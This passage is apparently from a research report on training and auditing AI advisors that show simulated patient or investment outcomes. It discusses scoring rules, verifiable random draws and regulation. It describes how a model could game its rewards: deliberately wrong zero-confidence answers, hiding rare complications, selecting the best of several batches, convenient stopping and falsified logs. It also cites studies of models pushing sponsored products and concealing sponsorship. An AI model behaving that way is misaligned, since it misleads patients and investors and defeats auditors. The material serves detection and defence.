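| Damani and colleagues | Six other sets of questions | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Same kind of question (trivia) | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Medical exam questions | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Common-sense questions | 0.28 | 0.29 |

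The gains carry over only partly to new subjects. Damani and colleagues say that the error there is often still high, though ordinary reinforcement learning did worse, raising it from 0.40 to 0.46. A developer who calibrates an advisor on general knowledge should therefore test it again on medical or financial risks.

All these figures measure a model's confidence in its own answers, not the risk to a patient. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also had their model state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, a scale on which a 2% risk rounds to zero.

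In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) came closer to what an advisor needs by training a model to give three answers with a probability for each. On a set of medical diagnosis problems, adding the Brier penalty cut the calibration error for the whole set of answers from 0.13 to 0.02. On hard trivia questions, the error fell only from 0.47 to 0.44. The model's three probabilities tended to add up to 1, even though the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. An advisor that did this could list infection, second operation and no complication with probabilities that add up to 100%, leaving no probability for a harm it had omitted.

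### Mistakes in the reward

A proper score can still reward wrong answers if the model controls the event it is forecasting. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models with the Brier or log score alone, and accuracy fell almost to zero. A model can get a perfect score by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Adding a point for correctness solved the problem, but only if the Brier penalty was not weighted too heavily. When they doubled the penalty, the expected reward became 2p² − p, where p is the model's chance of being right. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. On the hardest questions in one dataset, accuracy dropped from 21% to 10%.

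An advisor that only states the risk of a procedure cannot cheat like this, because it doesn't control whether the patient has a complication. An advisor that also earns points for a correct diagnosis could cheat this way.

A popular training method called GRPO can cause a different problem, overconfidence. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the average. The original version then divides these differences by their standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that this division made models highly overconfident about chance events, while two other training methods kept them well calibrated.

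For example, if the risk of a complication is 2% and an advisor reports 2%, each complication raises its estimate 49 times as much as each uneventful case lowers it. Uneventful cases are 49 times as common, so the changes cancel out. Dividing by the standard deviation makes all the changes about equal in size, so the estimate falls towards zero. Developers can leave out the division, as Tan and colleagues did.

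A model can also have low calibration error when it has learned very little. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an AI agent whose error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 after training, largely because it had learned that it rarely succeeded. In the clinic where younger patients have a 1% risk and older ones 4%, an advisor that tells everyone 2% is perfectly calibrated. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.0196, barely worse than the 0.0194 for giving each group the right figure. Developers should therefore also check whether the advisor predicts higher risks for the people who go on to have complications.

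### How scoring a sample trains an advisor to hide harm

Suppose a developer wants to train the display directly. An obvious method is to take the share of complications in the sample and score it as if it were a stated probability. The share in m honest draws averages p, with a variance of p(1 − p)/m. The expected Brier penalty is therefore

p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/m.

The second term penalises the advisor for sampling error, which honest draws always have. With a risk of 2% and a single draw, the expected penalty is 0.0392 for an honest advisor and 0.0200 for one that always shows a patient without complications. Training would therefore push the advisor never to show complications.

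| Patients shown | Penalty for honest random draws | Penalty for never showing a complication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0392 | 0.0200 |
| 20 | 0.0206 | 0.0200 |
| 49 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 100 | 0.0198 | 0.0200 |

At this level of risk, hiding the harm scores better than honest draws whenever the sample has fewer than 49 patients. With 100 patients, honest draws score better, but always showing exactly 2 complications scores better still, at 0.0196. Such a representative set is a good display if the advisor labels it as one, but an advisor that learned to compose these sets because they score well might describe them as random.

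### The repair from weather forecasting

Weather forecasters met this problem first. They run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and use the share of runs with rain as the probability of rain. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, studied "fair" scores, which reward a set of runs for behaving like draws from the same distribution as the real weather. If s is the share of complications in a sample of m patients, the fair version of the Brier score is

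(s − outcome)² − s(1 − s)/(m − 1).

For honest draws, s(1 − s) averages p(1 − p)(m − 1)/m. The correction therefore averages p(1 − p)/m, which equals the extra penalty for sampling error. At a 2% risk, honest draws now receive an average penalty of 0.0196 for any sample of two or more patients. Never showing a complication still receives an average penalty of 0.0200, because the correction is zero when s is zero. The formula does not work for a single draw because it would divide by zero.

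The correction also depends on independent draws, as *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) points out for weather models. A language model that writes all the patients in one reply could lower its penalty by coordinating them. If it always shows two patients, one of them with a complication, the Brier penalty is 0.25 whatever happens and the correction is also 0.25, so the fair penalty is zero. With 20 patients, it could always show exactly one complication. That makes the risk look like 5%, but the fair penalty is only 0.0180, lower than for honest drawing. To prevent this, the developer would have to generate each patient in a separate request.

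Fair scores evaluate the distribution a sample was drawn from, but a user sees only the sample. *Ensemble forecasts*, from the documentation for the forecasting library scoringrules, gives a similar reason for using the unadjusted score by default. For an advisor, this is a better reason to show a representative set of outcomes, openly labelled as such, than to use a reward that discourages honest draws.

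### Scoring investment returns and other amounts

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to amounts. For every possible return, it compares the predicted probability of getting that return or less with what happened, then adds up the squared differences. *OpenEstimate* (2025) uses CRPS to test language models' estimates.

For a sample, the fair version of the score is the average distance between the draws and the actual result, minus half the average distance between pairs of draws. Suppose an advisor shows yearly returns of −10%, 6% and 10%, and the fund returns 2%. The draws miss by 12, 4 and 8 points, or 8 on average. The pairs differ by 16, 20 and 4 points, or 13.3 on average, so the score is 8 minus half of 13.3, or about 1.3. Without the subtraction, the advisor would do best by showing the same middling return in every draw.

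The unadjusted version also counts each draw's distance from itself, which is zero, so it gives too little credit for spread. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) notes that the unadjusted version favours forecasts that vary too little. If returns follow a bell curve and the advisor shows 12 draws, the draws that score best on this version have a spread about 15% too narrow, which makes the fund look safer than it is.

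*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) used the unadjusted CRPS to reward a language model for sets of 12 predictions. The model predicted the properties of molecules and how much time or memory computer code would use. After rescaling every model's spread in the same way, the paper found that the share of true values inside the model's 90% ranges was off by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for ordinary training on examples and 42 for a reward that scored each prediction separately. So rewarding the whole set can work well, even with a slightly biased score.

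Even the fair CRPS only slightly penalizes an advisor for leaving out rare disasters. Suppose a fund has a 2% chance of losing 70% in a quarter, and its returns otherwise have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Leaving out the crash worsens the expected score by about 0.03, slightly less than shifting every ordinary return by one point would. Developers should score the probability of a large loss separately.

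### Why user ratings could favour pleasant samples

Developers also train models on users' ratings, often through a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Leng and colleagues found in 2024 that such reward models give higher scores to answers that express high confidence (cited in Bani-Harouni and colleagues). In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and later said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

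Neither case involved simulated outcomes, but the same pressure probably applies to them. Someone who hopes to have a procedure may prefer seeing 20 smooth recoveries to seeing 19 and an infection. If users are even slightly more likely to press thumbs-up when they see no complications, training will favour samples that leave complications out. Asking for ratings only after the real outcome would not help much, because 98 of 100 patients will have no complication and may be satisfied with an advisor that never showed one.

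Ratings are safer for things that cannot change the counts, such as whether an explanation is clear. Developers could also ask users who have seen the display how many patients in 100 they expect to have a complication, and reward displays that bring the answers close to the stated figure. The closest existing method is LACIE, which rewards a model according to how confident a simulated listener thinks it is. Bani-Harouni and colleagues compare LACIE with their own method. But Ge and colleagues' experiment showed that a language model is a doubtful substitute for a human listener here.

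### When outcomes arrive late or never

Training on real events works best when the results arrive quickly. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on questions about world events with known answers. On 1,265 new questions from the prediction market Polymarket, its best model had a calibration error of 0.06, or 6 percentage points, which is good for elections or prices but three times the size of a 2% risk. *FutureWorld* (2026) has AI agents forecast future events and rewards them using the Brier score once the answers are known.

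*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that rewards of this kind are sparse and delayed, and that rewarding a model for a single outcome may train it to invent reasons for whatever happened. In medicine and finance, much of the outcome data may also be missing, and a proper score then rewards the advisor for matching the records instead of the truth. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a complication, but 10 of them go to another hospital for treatment and the clinic records those 10 as having no complication. The advisor then scores best by reporting a 1% risk, although the true risk is 2%.

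The advice can also prevent the collection of data that would correct it. If an advisor overstates a procedure's risk and patients refuse, there are no outcomes to reveal the error, whereas if it understates the risk, more patients go ahead and their complications appear in the records. This is the hot-stove effect, and it could leave an advisor too pessimistic about treatments that few people choose.

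For investments, the main difficulty is that a thousand users who hold the same fund through the same year provide only one outcome. An advisor could therefore train on several good years without seeing a crash, and someone saving for retirement may not know the result for decades. Developers can use historical records, as long as these include funds that closed. For medical risks, they can use registries that follow patients between hospitals. Training on quick outcomes, such as complications within 30 days, is easier, but developers would have to check that the calibration carries over to slower ones.

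### Training the display or leaving the draws to code

Training can help a language model draw better samples. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave a small model a target distribution and had it make 64 separate draws. The reward for each draw was twice the difference between the target probability of its outcome and that outcome's share of the other 63 draws. If the target probability of a complication is 2%, a draw with a complication gets a reward of +0.04 when none of the other draws has one, and about −0.06 when three of them do.

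Leaving each draw out of its own comparison removes a bias towards repeating common outcomes. Arabi and colleagues also show that scoring the whole group at once can favour a model that never produces rare outcomes. Scoring a display with the Brier rule has the same problem. Feedback only on whether an outcome was too common or too rare also failed for rare events. An outcome with a target of 0.1% would settle at about 1.1%.

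The full method brought the model much closer to its targets, but not close enough for rare harms. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still about eight times too high. With the same error in a surgical risk, a user who looked at 20 simulated patients would have a 57% chance of seeing at least one harmed, instead of about 10%. A random-number generator can produce outcomes at the correct rate without any training.

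Developers should therefore use the describe-then-draw procedure: train the model to produce a calibrated distribution, and have code draw the sample from it. The model still has to copy the figures correctly and label the sample. A program can check both against the distribution and reward the model without waiting for real outcomes.

Researchers have tried calibration rewards on quizzes, mathematics, diagnosis problems and forecasts of world events, but apparently not on an advisor that tells people their own risks. Fair scores and rewards based on what users understood also seem untried on AI advisors. Rewarding understanding needs the most caution, because an advisor might learn to raise users' test scores without helping them decide.

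## Auditing the outcomes an advisor shows

After an advisor is trained, a clinic or bank can change what users see by editing the advisor's instructions or the software that draws the outcomes, so an audit has to examine the displays that real users saw. It should compare those displays with the stated probability, verify the random draws, compare stated risks with what later happened, and test whether irrelevant facts change the advice. Nobody seems to have run all of these checks on an advisor that simulates outcomes, so the procedure below borrows from statistics, cryptography and audits of other AI advice.

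### The records to keep

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The stated distribution and the group of patients it describes | Work out how often each outcome should appear |
| The source of each figure | Check that the advisor copied it correctly and chose a suitable group |
| The random seed and the software version | Recompute every outcome |
| Every draw, including discarded ones, and whether the user or the software ended the display | Look for selection and convenient stopping |
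| The final text and pictures | Compare what the user saw with what the software drew |
| The model version and the operator's instructions | Repeat the conversation and look for a commercial goal |

The software should number every run and write it to a log that it can add to but not edit. If a user saw run 415 and runs 411 to 414 are missing from the log, the auditor knows to ask about them. Storing a run's seed takes almost no space and allows all the random draws to be reproduced, but a seed cannot reliably reproduce a language model's wording, so the log must also contain the text.

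An auditor needs more than a written description of the system. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, tried to repeat an earlier audit of sponsored recommendations from its published description. Three hidden faults in their first version each shifted a result by tens of percentage points. One fault was that the model grading the answers also received the tested model's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors. As a result, the measured rate of concealed sponsorship was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original audit.

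### Comparing displays with the stated probability

A single display with no complications is weak evidence of dishonesty, because 13% of honest batches of 100 patients contain none when the risk is 2%. Five or more such batches out of ten are much more suspicious, because honest draws produce that many only about 0.6% of the time.

An auditor can detect a dishonest advisor more reliably by counting complications than by counting clean batches. An advisor that always shows the best of five batches will produce five or more clean ones in ten only about 65% of the time, so an auditor who counts clean batches would often miss the selection. Ten honest batches should contain about 20 complications in total. They contain 10 or fewer only about 1% of the time, compared with about 99% of the time for the dishonest advisor's ten batches.

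When there are several kinds of outcome, the auditor can use a chi-square test. For each kind, the auditor subtracts the expected count from the observed count, squares the difference and divides by the expected count. The sum of these figures measures how far the displays are from the stated distribution. For example, if 100 users each see 100 patients, with stated risks of 1.5% for an infection and 0.5% for a second operation, the expected counts are 150 infections and 50 second operations.

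| Outcome | Expected | Observed | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 150 | 120 | 6.0 |
| Second operation | 50 | 40 | 2.0 |
| No complication | 9,800 | 9,840 | 0.2 |

Honest draws would give a sum of at least 8.2 less than 2% of the time, which justifies a closer look. The usual form of the test is unreliable when expected counts are below about five. The expected counts in one user's batch are only 1.5 for infections and 0.5 for second operations, so the auditor has to pool displays from many users.

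An auditor who checks only total counts will miss some kinds of manipulation. An advisor could show exactly 2 complications to every user and call the set random, or it could show the right number in a convenient order.

| What the advisor does | What honest records look like | What its records look like |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a representative set random | 27% of batches contain exactly 2 complications | Every batch does |
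| Puts both complications at the end of a deck of 100 | Their average position is 50.5 | Their average position is 99.5 |
| Stops just before the first complication | The next patient would have had a complication 2% of the time | The next patient always would have |

Small departures from these patterns can be due to chance. Across 100 honestly shuffled decks, for example, the average position will fall between about 46.5 and 54.5 in 95% of audits. To test for convenient stopping, the auditor uses the seed to compute which patient would have come next. This test should cover only displays that the software ended, since users have their own reasons to stop.

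The auditor can pool users with different risks. If 600 users have a 1% risk, 300 have a 4% risk and each is shown 100 simulated patients, the displays should contain about 1,800 complications in total. The auditor should also test each treatment and age group separately, because an advisor that hides the complications of the clinic's own procedure and exaggerates those of the alternative could get the total right. Some of these tests will fail by chance, so the auditor should choose them in advance and use new data to repeat any that fail.

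Occasional cheating is much harder to find. If the advisor picks the best of five batches for only one user in twenty, the average falls only from 2 to 1.93 complications per batch, and the auditor would need several thousand batches to notice. With a complete log, the auditor would see the discarded batches immediately.

### Making the draw verifiable

An advisor could also falsify its log. A commit-and-reveal scheme makes this harder by fixing the distribution before anyone knows the outcomes. The scheme relies on a hash, a short string that anyone can compute from a file. Nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash.

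1. The advisor picks a long secret seed. It publishes a hash of a file containing that seed, the distribution, the number of patients and the rule for turning numbers into outcomes.
2. The user's device picks a second seed at random and sends it to the advisor.
3. For each patient, the software hashes both seeds together with the patient's place in the sequence and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.
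4. The published rule turns each number into an outcome, as in the describe-then-draw procedure.
5. The advisor reveals the file. Anyone can check that it matches the hash and recompute every outcome.

About one advisor seed in eight would give 100 patients without a complication, so without the user's seed, an advisor could try a few and publish the hash of one that did. The user's seed gives no protection if the clinic's own app chooses it.

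The advisor still learns the outcomes slightly before the user does, so it can reject them by faking a crash and starting again. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) describes the same weakness in lotteries, where a participant can stop the draw by refusing to reveal a number.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) shows how much abandoned draws can matter. Its protocol is for organisations that let auditors inspect a random sample of private data. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the organisation reveals 100. The chance that it reveals no bad items is 35% if it draws once, but 88% if it secretly draws five times and reveals only the sample with the fewest bad items.

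Their remedy is to give each commitment a name agreed in advance, such as "user 83, first question". Independent servers register only one commitment under each name, and the auditor later checks which one they hold. If the organisation doesn't reveal the sample it committed to, it fails the audit. A public service that releases a new random value every three seconds replaces the user's seed. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) prevents the same trick by having the verifier use the first available result after a set time. Its method gets randomness from a quantum computer, which is more than a medical advisor needs.

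Publicly checkable draws date back to at least 2004, when Eastlake's *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* described a method for choosing members of an internet standards committee.

A verified draw proves only that the outcomes came from the distribution the advisor committed to, not that the distribution is right for the user or that the model described the outcomes fairly. Few users will check a hash, so a consumer group or a browser extension would have to do it for them. An advisor that shows a representative set of outcomes needs none of this, because users can count the complications.

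### Comparing stated risks with what happened

An auditor needs to know what happened to real patients to find out whether 2% was the right figure. This calibration check takes a lot of data. If 20 of 1,000 patients who were told their risk was 2% have a complication, the 95% interval for the true rate is about ±0.9 percentage points. An advisor that gives 2% when the true rate is 3% would pass a check of this size about half the time. Narrowing the interval to ±0.2 points would take about 19,000 patients.

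Missing patients can distort a complication rate more than chance does. Suppose the clinic knows what happened to 900 of its 1,000 patients, and 18 of those 900, or 2%, had complications. If none of the other 100 had complications, the overall rate is 1.8%, and if all of them did, it is 11.8%. Neither extreme is likely, but patients with complications may well have gone to another hospital. If 10% of the missing patients had complications, the overall rate is 2.8%.

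Even 10 missing patients in 1,000 leave a percentage point of uncertainty, more than the margin for chance. The auditor should report the range with and without the missing patients, and try to trace a random sample of them through other hospitals' records.

The developer may also have changed the model by the time 1,000 results arrive. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored product in 45% of trials, compared with about 71% in the original audit. They suspect that OpenAI had updated the model without changing its name. If an auditor pools patients from several versions, the results may not apply to the current one.

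### Changing one irrelevant fact

A patient's risk does not depend on who sponsors the treatment or what answer the patient hopes to hear. An auditor can send the advisor pairs of requests that differ only in one of these facts, then compare the stated distributions, the simulated outcomes and the wording.

An auditor who controls the seed can easily compare the draws. With the same seed and the same 2% risk, both requests must produce exactly the same patients, so a single difference shows a problem. To check the wording, the auditor could remove the sponsor's name and ask readers how serious each complication sounds.

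Researchers have already run audits of this kind on AI recommendations. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as travel assistants with instructions to favour certain airlines. Eighteen of them recommended a sponsored flight in more than half of the trials, even though it cost almost twice as much. The models rarely lied about the flights, so an auditor who checked only their factual claims would have missed that Grok 4.1 often described the sponsored flight in more flattering terms and that Claude 4.5 Opus usually failed to disclose the sponsorship.

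When Maier and colleagues had the user first ask for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations from ten open-weight models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. An advisor that always starts with a fact box might get some of the same protection, though nobody has tested this with medical risks.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on health, finance and ten other subjects. They recorded which of two options each model preferred, then told it to sell the other. Among nine open-weight models, the share of replies pushing that option rose from 14% to 54%. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never pushed it.

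They also changed one sentence about the customer, from "Money is not an issue for me right now" to "Money is extremely tight for me right now". The open-weight models then used the customer's finances as a sales argument more often. Detection programs given only the replies identified this kind of pressure with 79% accuracy. But when a company had told the model to hide its goal, the programs could not reliably determine whether the company's instructions had caused the pressure, so an auditor needs to see those instructions.

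The effect of users' hopes is just as important to test, because users often reveal them. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found leading questions in about 23% of messages that asked chatbots about treatments. A patient might write, "This operation is pretty safe, isn't it?" *BASIL* (2025) offers a suitable design, which asks a model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with another person's opinion, and then with the user's own.

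*BASIL* measures the change in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A fall from 2% to 1% counts as 0.70 on this scale, while a fall from 50% to 49% counts as only 0.04. The scale therefore works well for rare harms, where one percentage point can be half the risk.

The auditor also has to know how much an advisor's answers vary when the request stays the same. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked seven models how much of its savings each of 800 real US households should hold in shares. They changed only the household's answer to a question about its willingness to take risks. For households whose answer changed, the recommended shareholding moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, while repeating an identical request moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Some change was reasonable, because willingness to take risks is relevant to investment advice,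 but an audit of sponsorship could also use repeated identical requests as a control.

To test whether a fact affects an advisor's answer, an auditor should send an identical copy of the request, a rephrased copy and a copy with the fact changed. Repeating the request is not enough, because a model's answer may change with any change in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% when they only rephrased a sentence. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) turned off random variation in the models' answers before adding facts such as insurance status to emergency cases. That prevents random differences between runs, but not changes caused by harmless rewording.

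Auditors can't practically test every fact that might influence an advisor. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) treats rerunning a model without a fact as the standard way to measure that fact's influence, but each additional fact needs its own reruns, and facts that matter only in combination need even more. Auditors should start with facts that affect the operator's income or reveal what the user wants.

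### Financial rules for simulated returns

FINRA, which regulates US brokers, already has rules for simulated outcomes. Brokers may not normally predict an investment's performance, but *2214. Requirements for the Use of Investment Analysis Tools* lets them offer interactive tools that simulate how likely different results are. The broker must explain the tool's method, limitations and key assumptions, and warn that results may vary with each use. It must also disclose whether the tool favours certain securities, for example because the broker earns money from selling them.

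FINRA can demand access to the tool and stop a broker from using it until the broker makes changes. In 2024, FINRA reminded brokers that its rules still apply when they use generative AI (InvestmentNews, *Follow the rules, ask questions when using gen AI, Finra tells firms*, 2024), so a broker's chatbot that simulates returns would probably fall under Rule 2214. The rule does not cover AI companies that are not FINRA members.

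Rule 2214 relies mainly on disclosure. It does not require brokers to keep discarded simulations or compare predictions with later returns. The warning that results may vary would do little to help a customer who saw only the best of five runs, although FINRA's general ban on misleading communications would still apply.

The EU went further by prescribing the calculation. Since 2018, firms have had to provide a short document showing possible future returns for many of the packaged investments they sell to the public. Deloitte's *PRIIPs* lists the four scenarios that most funds show: favourable, moderate, unfavourable and stressed. The original method used returns from the previous five years, which had been good. The investor group Better Finance (2018) warned that the results would be far too optimistic.

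*UK regulator offers ‘mis-leading’ Priip performance solution* (Hastings, 2018) reports that in January 2018 the UK regulator said firms could add explanations if they thought the required scenarios were too optimistic. Such a firm still had to give customers the misleading figure, along with an explanation of why they should not trust it. After consumer testing, the European Supervisory Authorities (2020) drafted changes. Investment Week's *PRIIPs* describes a revised method for most funds that uses at least ten years of returns and bases the unfavourable scenario on the worst result found.

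The UK chose to drop the scenarios. The FCA's *PS25/20* (2025) sets out the replacement rules, which take full effect in June 2027. According to the law firm Travers Smith, the main performance display under these rules is a line graph of the past ten years.

A firm could have followed the original EU method exactly, with reproducible calculations and displays that matched its distribution, and still misled its customers because the distribution came from an unusually good period. Using ten years of returns instead of five only partly reduces this risk. If yearly returns are independent and have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the sampling error of the average falls from 6.7 points over five years to 4.7 over ten. The UK's line graph avoids a false forecast, but it shows only one of the many decades an investor might face.

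### Who could run the audit

| Auditor | Access needed | Checks it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer group or university | Displays that users donate, and permission to test the public product | Pooled displays, published commitments and changed facts |
| Hospital or patient registry | Stated risks linked to patients' later records | Stated risks against real outcomes |
| Developer or operator | Its own logs and a test copy with a controllable seed | Everything except missing outcomes held elsewhere |
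| Regulator or independent auditor | The logs, operator's instructions, test copy and linked medical records | Everything |

An outside auditor should test the product that people use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that consumers asking for product recommendations do not usually use an API, the connection through which programmers reach a model. In its app, a company could put different instructions, software and displays around the same model.

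The developer can most easily run frequent checks but has a reason to overlook bad results. A regulator is more independent and can demand records, while a consumer group may notice problems that neither was looking for. If a hospital operates a medical advisor, the auditor will need records from both the hospital and the developer.

Patients may reasonably object to an auditor reading all their conversations. The protocol by Karamuk and colleagues could limit how many the auditor reads. The clinic would commit to its complete set of logs, and a public random value would then determine which 10% the auditor inspects. If the clinic had tampered with 50 of 1,000 conversations, the auditor would have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one of them. If it had tampered with only one, the chance would be 10%. The clinic could still leave conversations out before committing, so the auditor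 should compare the number of logs with an independent count, such as the number of appointments or the receipts on patients' devices.
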